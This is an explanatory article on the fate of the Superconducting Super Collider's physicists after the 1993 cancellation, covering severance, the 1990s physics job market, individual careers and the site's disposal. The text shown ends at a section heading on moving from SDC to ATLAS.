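# What happened to physicists after the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled

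## What was the Super Collider, and who worked on it?

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was a particle accelerator, 87 km in circumference, that the US Department of Energy (DOE) was building near Waxahachie, Texas, when Congress cancelled it in October 1993. People still discuss what happened to its physicists because a single decision ended the project their whole specialism had planned its future around, when academic jobs were already scarce. The question also matters to people who work on or fund an alignment agenda (a research programme built on one approach to making AI systems act as their developers or users intend), because a company or funder can also cancel such a programme.

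### Purpose, cost and cancellation

High-energy physics, or particle physics, is the study of elementary particles, largely by experiments at accelerators. A collider drives two beams of particles in opposite directions and makes them cross inside detectors, which record the particles produced. The SSC would have taken each of two proton beams to 20 trillion electron volts (TeV), for 40 TeV in a head-on collision. One electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. The SSC's collision energy would have been more than 20 times that of the Tevatron, the collider at Fermilab in Illinois (Riordan 2016, *A bridge too far*). Only about a tenth of the energy in a proton collision is available to make new particles, because each proton's energy is divided among the quarks and gluons inside it.

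Physicists wanted that energy mainly to find the Higgs boson. It was the leading candidate for explaining why particles have mass in the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and three of the four fundamental forces. The historian Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that theorists expected the Higgs to be so heavy that only a machine of the SSC's energy could produce it. It turned out to be much lighter. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, eventually found it with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was designed for 14 TeV but was running at about half that at the time.

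President Reagan endorsed the SSC in January 1987 on an estimate of $4.4 billion. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) reports that the estimate rose to $5.9 billion two years later, $8.3 billion two years after that, and at least $11 billion by the end. Some of the first increase may only reflect inflation, since Kevles puts the early estimate at roughly $6 billion once inflation is included. The second increase came from engineering changes. The designers simulated the roughly ten million turns that protons would make around the ring during filling and looked at how magnets had behaved at a German collider. They then decided to widen the opening of the main magnets from 40 to 50 mm and to double the energy at which protons entered the ring. Riordan estimates that reducing these design risks added roughly $2 billion to the cost.

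*Federal Research* (1993), testimony from GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that DOE's figure of $8.25 billion left out $1.2 billion that DOE expected other sources to pay. It also noted that limits on annual funding would lengthen the schedule and add another $1.6 to $2.4 billion. This last increase brought the total to between $11.05 and $11.85 billion.

Congress cancelled the project mostly over money. The American Institute of Physics's post-mortem, *Looking Back* (1993), lists the rising price, pressure to cut the federal deficit, the lack of significant foreign contributions and the laboratory's poor cost records. It adds that few opponents had called the science unworthy. The House voted against the SSC in June 1993, but the Senate voted to keep it in September. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send the spending bill back with instructions to terminate the collider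 (Voteview, *103rd Congress > House > Vote 495*, from the official roll call). Two days later, House and Senate negotiators agreed to end the project.

By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and the state of Texas another $409 million. The money had paid for about 23 km of finished tunnel, nearly complete housing for the first injector accelerator, and laboratories for building and testing magnets.

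### The people on the project

"The SSC's physicists" can mean several different groups, whose sizes differ by a factor of ten or more. It helps to sort them by who paid their salaries.

The Universities Research Association, which also managed Fermilab, ran the laboratory in Texas for DOE. The laboratory employed about 2,100 scientists, engineers, technicians and office staff. More than 250 of the staff were foreign scientists and engineers, from 38 countries, according to an official chronology from May 1994 that RootsWeb's *Super Collider* reproduces on a local-history site.

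Few of those 2,100 were physicists. In February 1994, Physics Today reported 150 high-energy physicists at the laboratory. Eighteen months later, its article *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reported 190 PhD physicists. Neither article explains the difference. The larger number most likely includes everyone with a physics doctorate, including the accelerator physicists who design and run the machines, while the smaller one covers only people who study the particles. This is a guess, and the two reporters may have had different lists. On either count, physicists made up less than a tenth of the payroll.

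So when the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom's Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* says thousands of physicists moved to the site, the claim can't be about laboratory staff. It may reflect confusion with the detector collaborations, groups of physicists from many universities and laboratories who were designing the experiments that would sit where the beams crossed. The two large collaborations, SDC and GEM, involved roughly 2,000 scientists and engineers from more than 200 institutions around the world. SDC formed in 1989 and had first-phase approval from DOE. GEM started in 1991 and was still under review when funding ended.

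Most members of SDC and GEM never worked for the laboratory. Universities paid their professors, and DOE or Texas paid for some of the equipment and junior staff. One research associate on GEM was funded through the University of Rochester, lived near Fermilab in Illinois, and commuted to Texas every two weeks. Physicists who had worked on the SSC without being on its payroll lost years of work, but Physics Today reported that many of them were still employed by a university or a DOE laboratory.

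This protection did not cover everyone in a university group. The Harvard Crimson reported that most of the Harvard professors involved could turn to projects they already had under way. But the university lost about half a million dollars in funding from Texas and DOE, and it laid off two engineers. Postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs between the PhD and a permanent post, were also at risk if their pay depended on an SSC grant.

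Among the contractors, General Dynamics was equipping a large factory in Louisiana to make the main bending magnets, Westinghouse was working on the same type of magnet in Texas, and Babcock and Wilcox was preparing to make focusing magnets in Virginia. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) expected the cancellation to affect about 15,000 jobs nationwide, whereas a fact sheet circulated by the project's supporters that summer attributed to DOE an estimate of 7,000 jobs created. Neither source explains how its number was calculated, so I would rely on them only for the order of magnitude. They do show that most of the jobs at stake belonged to people who were not physicists.

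It was also hard to separate contractors from laboratory staff. The laboratory had teamed up with two engineering corporations, EG&G and Sverdrup, to recruit quickly from a defence industry that was shrinking as the Cold War ended. Some of the engineers recruited this way rose to senior posts at the laboratory, where they clashed with the physicists over how to run a large project. An engineer who had built weapons systems before managing magnet production could fall back on a different career from a particle physicist's.

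### Who moved to Texas

A Central Design Group in Berkeley, California, drew up the plans for the SSC between 1984 and 1988. Riordan reports that many of its leading members then returned to their tenured positions in universities and national laboratories. Its director, Maury Tigner, whom Riordan thinks might have been the best choice for project manager, went back to Cornell. The group's second-tier managers went to Texas, as did many younger physicists without tenure.

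Senior physicists had several reasons not to move permanently to the Super Collider. Many older physicists regarded the Dallas–Fort Worth area as an intellectual backwater, and moving meant uprooting a family. Defence-industry engineers in senior positions also put some of them off. A few came temporarily or as consultants, so they kept their jobs at home.

How much a physicist stood to lose if the SSC was cancelled depended on what economists call an outside option, the best job a person could take if the present one ended. A tenured professor who advised the SSC from Cornell or Stanford could keep the job he already held, while a 32-year-old who had gone to Waxahachie from a postdoc would have to find a new one. A new laboratory with an uncertain budget was most attractive to people who had no permanent post to give up, so the physicists most at risk if Congress cut the funding tended to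 be the ones least able to absorb the loss. They would also all be looking for work in the same few months, with much the same experience.

Riordan gives no count of tenured and untenured staff, so this pattern is a historian's judgement, and there were clear exceptions. Los Angeles Times' *A Costly Monument to 'Big Science' Difficulties* (1993) interviewed Jim Siegrist, who had resigned a professorship at Berkeley two years earlier to move to Texas with his wife and two young sons. He said it had seemed implausible that Congress would go back on its 1990 commitment to build. Henry Lubatti, who had moved from Seattle, was 56. Siegrist's case suggests that what mattered most was whether a person had kept a post elsewhere. People often lacked one because they were young or untenured, but a full professor who resigned lacked one too.

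Foreign staff could be even worse off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future* (1993) described two dozen Russian physicists who had moved to Waxahachie and whose home institutions could offer them very little, because Russia's economy and research had collapsed. One colleague, Guenakh Mitselmakher, had left a well-paid job elsewhere in Europe and brought his wife and two children, one by then in college.

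### The terms of the shutdown

Congress redirected the $640 million that would have paid for another year of construction to an "orderly termination" of the project. According to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993), full-time employees of contractors and designated subcontractors who lost their jobs through the termination could receive up to 90 days' pay, plus reasonable relocation expenses and assistance. The laboratory's own staff were covered because the Universities Research Association was a contractor to DOE. A postdoc on a university payroll seems to have had no claim unless DOE had designated the university as a subcontractor.

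The 90 days ran from the date of the termination notice. The laboratory sent notices to nearly 2,000 people between Thanksgiving and Christmas 1993, so pay would have ended between late February and late March 1994 for anyone not kept on to help with the closure. That is a short time to find a research post, though the October vote had given people a few weeks' warning. Some employees stayed much longer, and the last of the laboratory's physicists left for a new job in June 1995.

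Severance was a modest part of the shutdown cost. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) found that DOE had $735 million available for the shutdown, including both older funds and the new appropriation, and that the estimated cost was $568 million. That estimate included $78 million for severance packages and $173 million for closing out subcontracts. Divided among the roughly 2,000 people who got notices, the severance money would have come to about $39,000 each. Employees of subcontractors were also eligible, so the true average was probably lower.

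### General and specific skills

Three months' pay covers a gap between jobs, but it doesn't make up for the loss when someone's next job doesn't use what they know. How much a physicist lost in this way depended on the kind of skills they had. Economists call skills human capital and distinguish between general human capital, which is worth about as much to many other employers as to the current one, and specific human capital, which loses much of its value outside one employer, project or field.

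John McGill, an accelerator physicist at the SSC, spent his last year there running, and gradually shutting down, the laboratory's computing department. He told Physics Today that potential employers had called him because of what he had learned about client-server systems, in which many desktop machines draw on data and programs held on a central one. Many companies were installing such systems in the early 1990s, so his knowledge was in demand outside physics.

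Work on the SSC's superconducting magnets gave physicists more specialized knowledge. In August 1992 the laboratory cooled a string of five bending magnets and one focusing magnet and ran them together for the first time, to test the basic unit of the planned ring. A physicist who had spent several years on that work knew how those magnets behaved, which faults to look for and what the test equipment could reliably measure. A fair amount of this knowledge would be useful at another accelerator laboratory, but almost none of it at a software company.

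Soon after the cancellation, a National Research Council committee led by Robert White, president of the National Academy of Engineering, advised Texas on what to do with the site. Its first recommendation was to keep perhaps 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers who understood the magnets and the computers, at a cost of $20 to $30 million a year, or 3 to 5% of the termination money. The committee warned that without them the state would have little chance of using the facilities for anything else, and that it had a few months at most before the best of them took other jobs.

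## What job market did the physicists enter?

The physicists who left the SSC in 1994 entered a job market that had been worsening for about four years. Physics Today's *Signs of Tighter Job Market Grow; More Than Recession at Work* (1992) reported that the magazine had carried 28% fewer recruitment advertisements in 1991 than two years earlier. Amherst, a small college in Massachusetts, had received 800 applications for a single advertisement. That number exaggerates the competition, because the advertisement was open-ended and word processors had made it easy to apply for many jobs. Hardly anyone the magazine interviewed called the situation dire. New PhDs were still finding postdocs without much trouble, but then had difficulty finding permanent posts.

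Universities in Texas were an exception because of the SSC. Texas A&M had been promised 11 collider-related posts over ten years. The cancellation therefore put openings in particle physics at risk while increasing the number of particle physicists looking for work.

### Openings and applicants

Roman Czujko, who ran AIP's employment statistics, estimated that PhD physicists had about 850 openings in 1990 in the "traditional" sectors, which he defined as research posts in universities, industry and government laboratories. His estimate had fallen to about 750 by early 1995, according to *Job Market Grows Bleaker* (1995), an APS News report from a meeting of the American Physical Society (APS). US universities awarded 1,450 physics PhDs in 1994, nearly 60% more than at the low point of 1982. Part of that growth only made up for the academic slump of the 1970s, since they had awarded about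 1,600 in 1971.

These totals are rough. In *The Physics Job Market*, Kirby and Czujko (1993) estimated about 800 openings for 1992. A survey of physics departments found 440 academic posts, and a survey of federally funded research centres found 180. Nobody had counted jobs in industry, so they assumed that 5% of the 3,500 industrial physicists who were doing physics would leave and that companies would replace them, which added 175. More than a fifth of the total is therefore an assumption. Almost half of the academic posts were in departments that awarded no PhDs, so "research" is also a generous label if Czujko counted the same way in his other estimates.

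The count of openings excludes jobs in fields like engineering and software, so two new PhDs for every opening doesn't mean that half of them ended up unemployed. Physicists had long worked outside physics, and in 1989, 43% of the 31,400 employed physics PhDs did so. Kirby and Czujko also estimated that about 1,150 of the 1,346 people who earned PhDs in 1992 entered the permanent US labour pool, because some of the foreign graduates left.

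But new graduates also had to compete with everyone who was already looking. Czujko estimated that at least 2,800 postdocs wanted permanent jobs. Of the people physics research departments hired in 1994, about a quarter were experienced physicists from industry and the national laboratories, 22% had earned their PhDs abroad, and only 27% had held a PhD for less than five years. If the same share applied to the 225 openings these departments reported in 1992, recent PhDs got about 60 of these jobs a year nationwide. So the ratio understates the difficulty for people who would accept only university research and overstates it for people who would take other technical work.

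The SSC laboratory's 150 to 190 physicists equalled a fifth to a quarter of a year's job openings in all of physics, and most of those openings were in other specialisms. Kevin Aylesworth's October 1990 letter in Physics Today, *After the Postdoc, Dwindling Prospects*, had already listed experimental high-energy physics as a field where jobs were traditionally scarce. Aylesworth was a postdoc at the Naval Research Laboratory.

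### Why there were too few jobs

Weak government funding reduced hiring at universities. Czujko blamed deteriorating federal support, which Aylesworth explained was especially hard on younger people because universities wanted physicists who could bring in outside grants. When agencies had little money for new projects, a person with an established record was a safer choice. Tight state budgets also reduced hiring. The University of Massachusetts at Amherst normally hired about 70 people a year across the campus, but hired roughly 20 in 1991 and planned no hires in physics for 1992.

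Cuts at industrial laboratories left fewer jobs for physicists and more people applying for them. IBM planned to reduce the number of its physicists working in physics by about a third in 1993, and AT&T shifted towards applied research and computer science. Some of the senior people who left had international reputations and took university posts that might otherwise have gone to younger physicists. The companies mostly didn't replace them.

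The end of the Cold War had a similar but smaller effect at the government laboratories. Livermore and Los Alamos, which design nuclear weapons, each retired hundreds of scientists within a couple of years. But across nine DOE laboratories, the number of scientists fell by only 2% between 1991 and 1992, from 9,628 to 9,440, and the number of engineers rose by 7%. Applicants suffered mainly because the laboratories stopped growing. Jobs for physicists at federally funded centres grew by 2.5% a year in the 1980s, but by only about 1% in 1991.

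Competition from scientists from the former Soviet Union is probably the most overrated of the four causes of the job shortage. PhD-granting departments hired just over 50 of these scientists in three academic years, nearly a tenth of their new staff. That mattered in a market with so few posts, but it can't account for most of the shortage.

The number of physics PhDs awarded each year rose 45% in the decade to 1992. Almost all of the increase came from foreign students, while the number of US citizens earning PhDs stayed around 700 a year.

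### The postdoc queue

A physicist who finished a postdoc without finding a permanent job could often take another postdoc. This kept people in research, but they then competed with the next class of graduates. Suppose that each year 1,150 physicists enter the market and 800 permanent jobs open, and that nobody gives up. After one year 350 people are still waiting, and after three years 1,050 are, so the fourth class competes with a group almost as large as itself.

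The real queue grew more slowly, because people did give up. University departments that awarded PhDs had 1,287 physics postdocs in 1980 and 1,721 in 1991, and other laboratories and companies had about 500 more. The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed people who had earned PhDs between 1990 and 1992 (Regets 1997, *What's Happening in the Labor Market for Recent Science and Engineering Ph.D. Recipients?*). Half of those who were postdocs in 1993 had moved into regular jobs by 1995, but 45% were still postdocs. These figures cover all of science and engineering. In physics, only 15.6% held tenured or tenure-track posts four to six years after the PhD.

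Unemployment figures don't reflect most of this, because postdocs count as employed. The unemployment rate among PhD physicists was only 1.6% in 1992. The figures also depend on when a survey is taken. Czujko reported that 12% of the class of 1993 were unemployed around graduation, whereas AIP's usual figures of 2 or 3% describe new PhDs about six months later. The length of job searches is a better sign of trouble. Among new PhDs who found permanent jobs, 7% of the class of 1980 had searched for more than six months, compared with 22% of the class of 1991.

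Czujko's *Status Report on Physics* reports that the share of new PhDs who took postdocs fell from about 60% in the late 1980s and early 1990s to about 40% for the classes of 1995 and 1996, then rose to about half in 1997. Published shares are harder to interpret because they depend on which graduates are counted. Ellis (1993), in *Initial Employment of Physics Doctorate Recipients*, found that 53% of the class of 1992 took US postdocs, but 63% of those who wanted to work in the United States did. Still, Czujko's figures seem to come from a single series, and a fall of 20 percentage points is too large to be explained by definitions alone.

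The fall could be a sign of distress, if research groups had run out of money for postdocs and graduates took whatever other work they could get. Unemployment and involuntary work outside the field would then probably have risen. In NSF's surveys, unemployment among physicists one to three years past the PhD fell from 5.3% in April 1993 to 2.9% in April 1995, while the share involuntarily working outside their field rose slightly, from 6.1% to 6.7%. This evidence is indirect, because the second survey covered people who had graduated before the class of 1995.

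There is more evidence that graduates were finding better jobs elsewhere. Czujko described a major shift among the classes of 1996 and 1997 towards industrial jobs outside physics, mostly in engineering, software, and modelling for finance and business. Those jobs probably paid much better than postdocs. In the class of 1992, US citizens in potentially permanent jobs had a median salary of $46,000, compared with $32,000 for those in postdocs. By the end of the decade, research groups were struggling to fill postdocs they had money for, which would be unlikely if graduates were desperate for work. For 1995 and 1996, the most likely explanation is a mixture of distress and better opportunities. Jobs outside physics were getting easier to find, and graduates who had watched friends start a third postdoc had less reason to turn them down.

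### The forecast of a shortage

Many of the job seekers had started graduate school expecting employers to compete for them. NSF analysts had projected a "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010, according to *NSF Review* (Wells 1992), GAO testimony to Congress. Most press accounts gave the figure as 675,000.

Physics Today's *Young Scientists' Network Provides Forum for Electronic Activism* (1993) explained the calculation's basic flaw, which was that the analysts never estimated how many scientists employers would want. The number of Americans of college age was falling, so the analysts estimated how far the number of science graduates would fall below the record output of the mid-1980s each year, and added up the differences. This method would have produced a shortfall even if demand had collapsed. The calculation also concerned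 bachelor's degrees, so it had little bearing on research posts for people with PhDs.

NSF sent the study to more than 2,000 people, with a disclaimer that it wasn't official policy. NSF's director, Erich Bloch, still cited its data publicly, and the "shortfall" became a "looming shortage" as others repeated it. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage of Scientists*, Atkinson, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, proposed 3,000 new fellowships for PhD students in science and engineering. When Congress later asked who had reviewed the study, NSF named nine people. Eight told GAO they had given no formal comments, and the ninth couldn't remember. Some of NSF's own staff had objected earlier. The hearing record catalogued in Marr (2010), *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, includes two critical internal reviews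 of a 1989 version of the projections.

It's less clear that the forecast drew many more people into physics. The number of US citizens earning physics PhDs had not risen by 1992, but most students who enrolled because of the 1987 study would have graduated after that. The complaint that the forecast gave students false expectations, and so less reason to prepare for other careers, is better supported.

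Aylesworth founded the Young Scientists' Network in May 1990 to challenge the forecast. He had informally polled 25 postdocs and recent PhDs who had been searching for permanent research jobs for three to six months, and none had found one. The sample wasn't random, but he used the result to argue for a proper survey of demand. His emailed newsletter had about 200 subscribers at the start of 1992 and more than 2,000, in 35 countries, by the spring of 1993. Members exchanged job leads and practical advice. They also sent letters and data to the staff of a House subcommittee investigating the forecast, and Aylesworth testified at its hearing in April 1992. The following winter, members collected 624 signatures to put four candidates on the APS ballot. One member, El-Kareh, wrote that they wanted the truth about jobs and were not seeking special treatment.

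The network also had some connection with the SSC. Three months after the cancellation, its newsletter directed readers to back issues stored on a computer in the SSC laboratory's internet domain (Young Scientists' Network, 1994).

### The recovery by 2000

AIP's own forecasts then erred in the other direction, toward pessimism. In March 1995 Czujko thought the market was unlikely to improve within three years. *The Physics Job Market* (Kirby and Czujko 2001) later described a steady improvement since 1993 and attributed it largely to the strong economy and the growth of high-tech industry, including its demand for software. Only 12% of new PhDs who found potentially permanent jobs now needed more than six months to do so. The annual number of new PhDs was also falling by 3 to 4%, which reduced competition.

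Department chairs told AIP that a single faculty opening attracted 500 or more applications around 1994, slightly more than 100 in 1998, and 50 to 80 a year or so later. In the autumn of 2000, several reported 30 or fewer. These reports are anecdotal, but the fall is too steep to dismiss.

The growth in academic jobs was probably more modest. Kirby and Czujko wrote that openings had risen by more than 50% since 1991–92, from 440 to 510 tenured or tenure-track posts plus more than 180 temporary ones. In an earlier article, they had described the 440 as a percentage of professorial staff, which suggests that it left out temporary posts. If so, tenured and tenure-track openings rose by only about 16%. Many of the new opportunities were outside physics. Of the 1998 graduates who went straight into potentially permanent jobs, only 43% worked primarily in physics.

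For someone who left physics in 1994, the recovery helped mainly if they wanted to stay out, because they would already have had several years' experience when companies began competing for technical staff. Returning to physics was harder. A later American Institute of Physics study of people who earned PhDs between 1996 and 2001 found that the first job after any postdoc set the course of a career, although it had no data on why. Hiring committees had also become more cautious, because setting up a new experimentalist at a leading university could cost $800,000 or more, and they would have found it hard to choose a candidate with no recent research.

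*The Current Employment Situation for Graduate Degree Recipients by Discipline* (Mulvey, 2009) shows that in 2001, 30% of those who earned physics PhDs between 1991 and 1995 were working in universities and colleges, compared with 36% of those who earned them in the previous five years. The gap is not large, and some of the later graduates may have preferred industry, but it remained despite the recovery.

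The good years were also short. The physicist Orzel, who found his own academic job during them, quotes figures showing that 43% of new PhDs took postdocs in 2000 and that the share later climbed back to nearly 70%. A physicist in 1994 who wanted to wait for the better market would have needed to spend about five more years in temporary posts, when AIP's statisticians saw no improvement coming.

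## Where did the laboratory's own physicists go?

The best available estimate is that about half of the SSC's physicists found work outside physics. It comes from a single sentence in the August 1995 issue of *Physics Today*, which attributed the estimate to the 28 October 1994 issue of *Science*. *Physics Today* didn't explain how *Science* arrived at the figure, which could have come from a survey, a count by the personnel office or one manager's impression.

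### The estimate that half left

About 95 people left if the estimate applies to all 190 of the laboratory's PhD physicists, or about 75 if it applies only to the 150 high-energy physicists counted in early 1994.

It's also unclear what "the field" means. *Physics Today* seems to have read it as physics in general, because the sentence before the estimate says that many had left physics altogether. If *Science* meant particle physics, the half would include people who had moved to medical physics or materials research, and the number who left physics would be smaller.

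We also cannot assume that the other half stayed in physics. A year after the vote, some physicists were still on the laboratory's payroll and others were probably still looking for work. Some of them may have left physics later, and some who had already left may have returned.

It is plausible that about half of the laboratory's physicists left physics within a year. The job market could hardly have absorbed them all at once, and physicists already commonly worked outside the field. But many of those who 
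did would have moved gradually over their careers. The SSC's physicists were all working in physics in October 1993, so for half of them to leave within a year would be unusually fast.

The only other figure on destinations comes from a hiring plan. John Peoples, the director of Fermilab, took over to close the SSC laboratory after its director, Roy Schwitters, resigned in November 1993. Peoples said he would hire 18 of the 150 high-energy physicists (12%) for Fermilab, where Physics Today reported that 120 people would retire or leave within a few months. If he did hire all 18 and half of the 150 stayed in particle physics, Fermilab would have taken about a quarter of those who stayed, and the other 57 would have needed posts at universities and other laboratories.

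Nobody seems to have published a full list of destinations, the salaries people earned in their new jobs, or the number who later returned to physics. The Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* lists outplacement (help finding new jobs) among the activities paid for with the termination money, and whoever provided that help probably knew where many people went. But neither that request nor the department's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* gives any results. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) breaks down the 2,595 people eligible for severance by employer, but doesn't cover what they did next.

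*Tunnel Visions*, a book about the project by Riordan and two fellow historians, draws on more than 100 interviews, according to the University of Illinois' page about the book. Interviews can trace individual careers, but people chosen for what they knew about the project's rise and fall are unlikely to be a fair sample of its physicists.

Without salary data, it is hard to judge how much harm the cancellation did, because a physicist who doubled their pay in software and one who took the first job on offer would both count as working "outside the field".

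### How quickly people left

In the week of the October vote, Jack Storey, an associate director who had given up a prestigious job in Boston, told the Los Angeles Times that many people at the laboratory were frightened. Jim Siegrist, the former Berkeley professor, expected he would have to leave Texas.

The laboratory had little reason to keep people for long. The Christian Science Monitor's *Picking Up the Pieces Of the Super Collider* put the payroll at more than $12 million a month, and one electrical engineer said he and his colleagues now had time for an extra hand of bridge at lunch. The Los Angeles Times reported in mid-February 1994 that half of the 2,200 workers were due to be laid off that month. They would receive a $15,000 allowance and 60 days' severance pay, rather than the 90 days' pay that Congress had permitted.

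Some people took new jobs before their notice ran out. Dave Lambert, a computer scientist, started work in the retail petroleum business in mid-January, according to The Battalion's *Super Collider closing forces scientists to discover new jobs in private sector* (1994). His skills were in demand in many industries, so his quick move is weak evidence of how physicists fared.

The last physicist left in mid-June 1995, 20 months after the vote, but a typical physicist probably left much earlier. The date applies only to people the laboratory still employed as physicists. John McGill, an accelerator physicist who was closing down the computing department, seems to have still been working there when Physics Today interviewed him that summer.

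### Individual cases

Fred Gilman, the last person employed as a physicist at the laboratory, became the Buhl Professor of Theoretical Physics at Carnegie Mellon University in July 1995. He had been associate director of the physics research division and then the laboratory's deputy director. His case shows that a senior physicist could still get an excellent academic post in a very poor job market. Unlike most of his colleagues, he also had a salary until shortly before his new job began.

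George Yost, who had been a leader of the GEM detector collaboration, benefited less from his seniority. He helped manage the SSC library until his employment ended in April 1995. Eighteen months after the vote, he was still hoping for a permanent job in physics. He had taught himself Visual Basic, a programming language for writing Windows software, and planned to support himself with contract work if he could get any.

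McGill had better prospects outside physics, because employers had already called him about his knowledge of client-server systems rather than his training in accelerators. Staying to help with the closure may have helped prepare him for another career. Physics Today didn't report any job offers, though, and McGill still saw a few openings in accelerator research.

He also wondered whether many physicists had overreacted at first by seeing "nothing but darkness and death for the field". If he was right, some of those who left could have found work in physics but no longer thought it worth looking. The estimate of half would then reflect pessimism about the field as well as the shortage of jobs.

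Jim Dunlea's account fits this explanation. Dunlea, who had earned his PhD at Ohio State in 1987, was the GEM research associate paid through the University of Rochester, so strictly he wasn't one of the laboratory's own physicists. After the cancellation, he didn't see much of a future in high-energy physics and wasn't sure what he wanted to do. His CV would have shown years of work on a detector that was never built, and he found it hard to get people "to understand what you did and what skills you had".

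Dunlea found work with I-Kinetics, a consulting firm that helped companies use new information systems. Its president had been a physicist, so Dunlea had less to explain. By February 1994, four months after the vote, he was working through the firm at Fidelity Investments in Boston. His search was short partly because he was lucky to find such an employer, and another physicist with the same abilities could have searched for much longer. Physics Today presented his new job as a move from physics to finance, but I-Kinetics was an information technology business and Fidelity was its client.

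Malcolm Duncan, a theorist who was never on the SSC payroll either, changed careers more completely. He had worked on early calculations of the physics that the collider would study, and was teaching at the University of Iowa when Congress cancelled it. He entered law school in 1994 and joined a Chicago intellectual property firm in 1998, according to Houghteling's *Malcolm Duncan and the New Laws of Physics*. Duncan said the cancellation convinced him that he had to leave physics. But he might well have left even if the SSC had survived, because he had spent about a decade in temporary posts, hated applying for a new one every couple of years, and had no prospect of tenure at Iowa.

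These cases are too few to check the estimate. Of the three people who worked for the laboratory itself, only Gilman had a permanent physics post by the summer of 1995. Physics Today may also have found it easier to reach people still in Texas, where it said only some of the former SSC physicists were working.

### Physicists from the former Soviet Union

The two dozen Russian physicists who had moved to Waxahachie might also have had to leave the United States after losing their jobs. Anyone whose work permission depended on the laboratory would have needed a new sponsor. The Christian Science Monitor didn't report what visas they held, so it isn't clear how many were in this position.

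For the Russian physicists, going home would probably have meant leaving research. Vladimir Glebov said he had joined the SSC because it was impossible to do good science in Russia. Oleg Prokofiev, from St Petersburg, said that bread and milk now mattered more there than science. Prokofiev was one of several hundred physicists from the former Soviet Union who had put years of work into the SSC, most of whom had evidently stayed in their own countries.

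American universities were unlikely to hire all two dozen, because the country's PhD-granting physics departments had been hiring only about 17 scientists a year from the former Soviet Union.

Guenakh Mitselmakher, a Lithuanian physicist at the laboratory, saw a risk to international security as well. He argued that the SSC had given people from the Soviet military industry peaceful work, and that making bombs was much simpler than what they were doing in Texas. He showed the newspaper a letter to Vice President Gore from Stanislav Shushkevich, the leader of Belarus, who hoped the project would employ former Soviet nuclear weapons scientists. Both men wanted to save the SSC. The article appeared about two weeks after the vote, too early to show where the physicists ended up, and it offers no evidence that anyone returned to weapons work.

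### The proposal to keep 100 people

In January 1994, a National Research Council panel urged Texas to keep about 100 scientists and engineers, calling the staff "the most rapidly wasting asset". The magnets and computers could sit unused for a while, but the people who understood them would soon find other jobs. The panel also thought working magnet facilities could strengthen the American position in talks about joining the LHC.

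The 100 people kept on, with supporting staff, would maintain the facilities, work with Fermilab and CERN, and develop possible uses in enough detail for "businesslike decisions", according to AIP's *National Research Council Panel Makes Recommendations Regarding SSC* (1994). The panel's estimate of $20 to $30 million a year works out to $200,000 to $300,000 for each of them. The laboratory's payroll averaged only about $70,000 a year per employee, so most of the money would presumably have gone to supporting staff and upkeep. The estimate was rough, since the panel had spent one full day touring the site and had little information about costs. A separate panel appointed by the governor of Texas also recommended keeping 100 scientists, for one year.

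Written records were a poor substitute for the people who had left. The Department of Energy's *Management Advisory Report on Universities Research Association's Documentation and Technical Closeout Activities* (1995) found that managers had discussed a records system for more than three years without setting one up for the whole laboratory. When the audit began in August 1994, 55,928 of the 82,932 technical documents collected, or 67%, lacked a code showing which part of the project they belonged to. Staff had coded most of them by October, but the auditors warned that the indexing might be imprecise because those staff hadn't written the documents. The department's central information office had also not received 234 of the laboratory's 1,114 reports, papers and similar products.

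DOE doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. Its budget request for 1995 lists severance, outplacement, records and studies of the site among the uses of the termination money, but no retained group of specialists. This may be partly because DOE learned too late that it had the money. When Congress ended the project, DOE officials thought that closing it could cost about $1.1 billion, far more than they had. They didn't issue a lower estimate until February 1994, when half the workforce was due to leave. By mid-March the estimate had fallen so far that DOE had $167 million to spare before any settlement with Texas. That would have paid for the 100 people for at least five years, but by then many of the best candidates had probably gone.

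### What happened to the site

Some of the laboratory's scientists wanted $2 billion to finish the four smaller accelerators that would have fed the main ring. A cheaper plan was to spend about $60 million completing the linear accelerator, the first in the chain, and use its protons to treat cancer. A Texas advisory panel considered about 60 suggestions for the site and recommended three in February 1994: a superconductivity centre, a regional computing centre, and a facility for cancer treatment and research on radioactive isotopes. DOE gave the state $6 million to develop them.

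None of the plans had secure funding for running costs. The superconductivity centre alone would have needed $20 to $40 million a year. DOE asked for another $180 million for 1995, partly to support new uses of the site, but Congress refused. According to GAO, congressional negotiators did agree to let DOE spend $65 million of the existing termination money on completing partly built facilities. Reviewers generally found the proposed uses beneficial and feasible, but DOE told Congress it didn't expect to request more money for them, and began offering its other programmes most of the equipment it had reserved.

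The proposal for a cancer centre lasted longest, although the National Research Council panel had rejected it because of its cost and its distance from established hospitals. DOE and Texas set aside the $65 million to build the centre, but in May 1995 the state legislature refused to pay for running it and ordered the sale of the state's property at the site. A programme to improve science teaching in Texas received about $2 million worth of furniture, office equipment and portable buildings.

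By then almost nobody was left to run a research centre. The people who could have developed the proposals needed salaries while Texas and DOE looked for funding, and few could wait 18 months for an answer.

Finding a use for the buildings took much longer. The Seattle Times' *Physics Project Never Materialized* (1999) reported that the site was being sold off in pieces, and Physics Today's *What's left of the Superconducting Super Collider?* (2009) listed the land and facilities at $20 million. CERN Courier's *Tunnel visions* (2016) names Magnablend, a chemical company, as the owner of what remained.

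## How did some teams carry their work to other experiments?

Some groups in the detector collaborations stayed in research by moving together, whereas Fermilab planned to hire laboratory physicists individually. A group at the DOE's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory moved from SDC to ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the LHC. Two leaders of GEM went to LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, where their experience of running a large project was more useful than their knowledge of particle detectors.

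### From SDC to ATLAS

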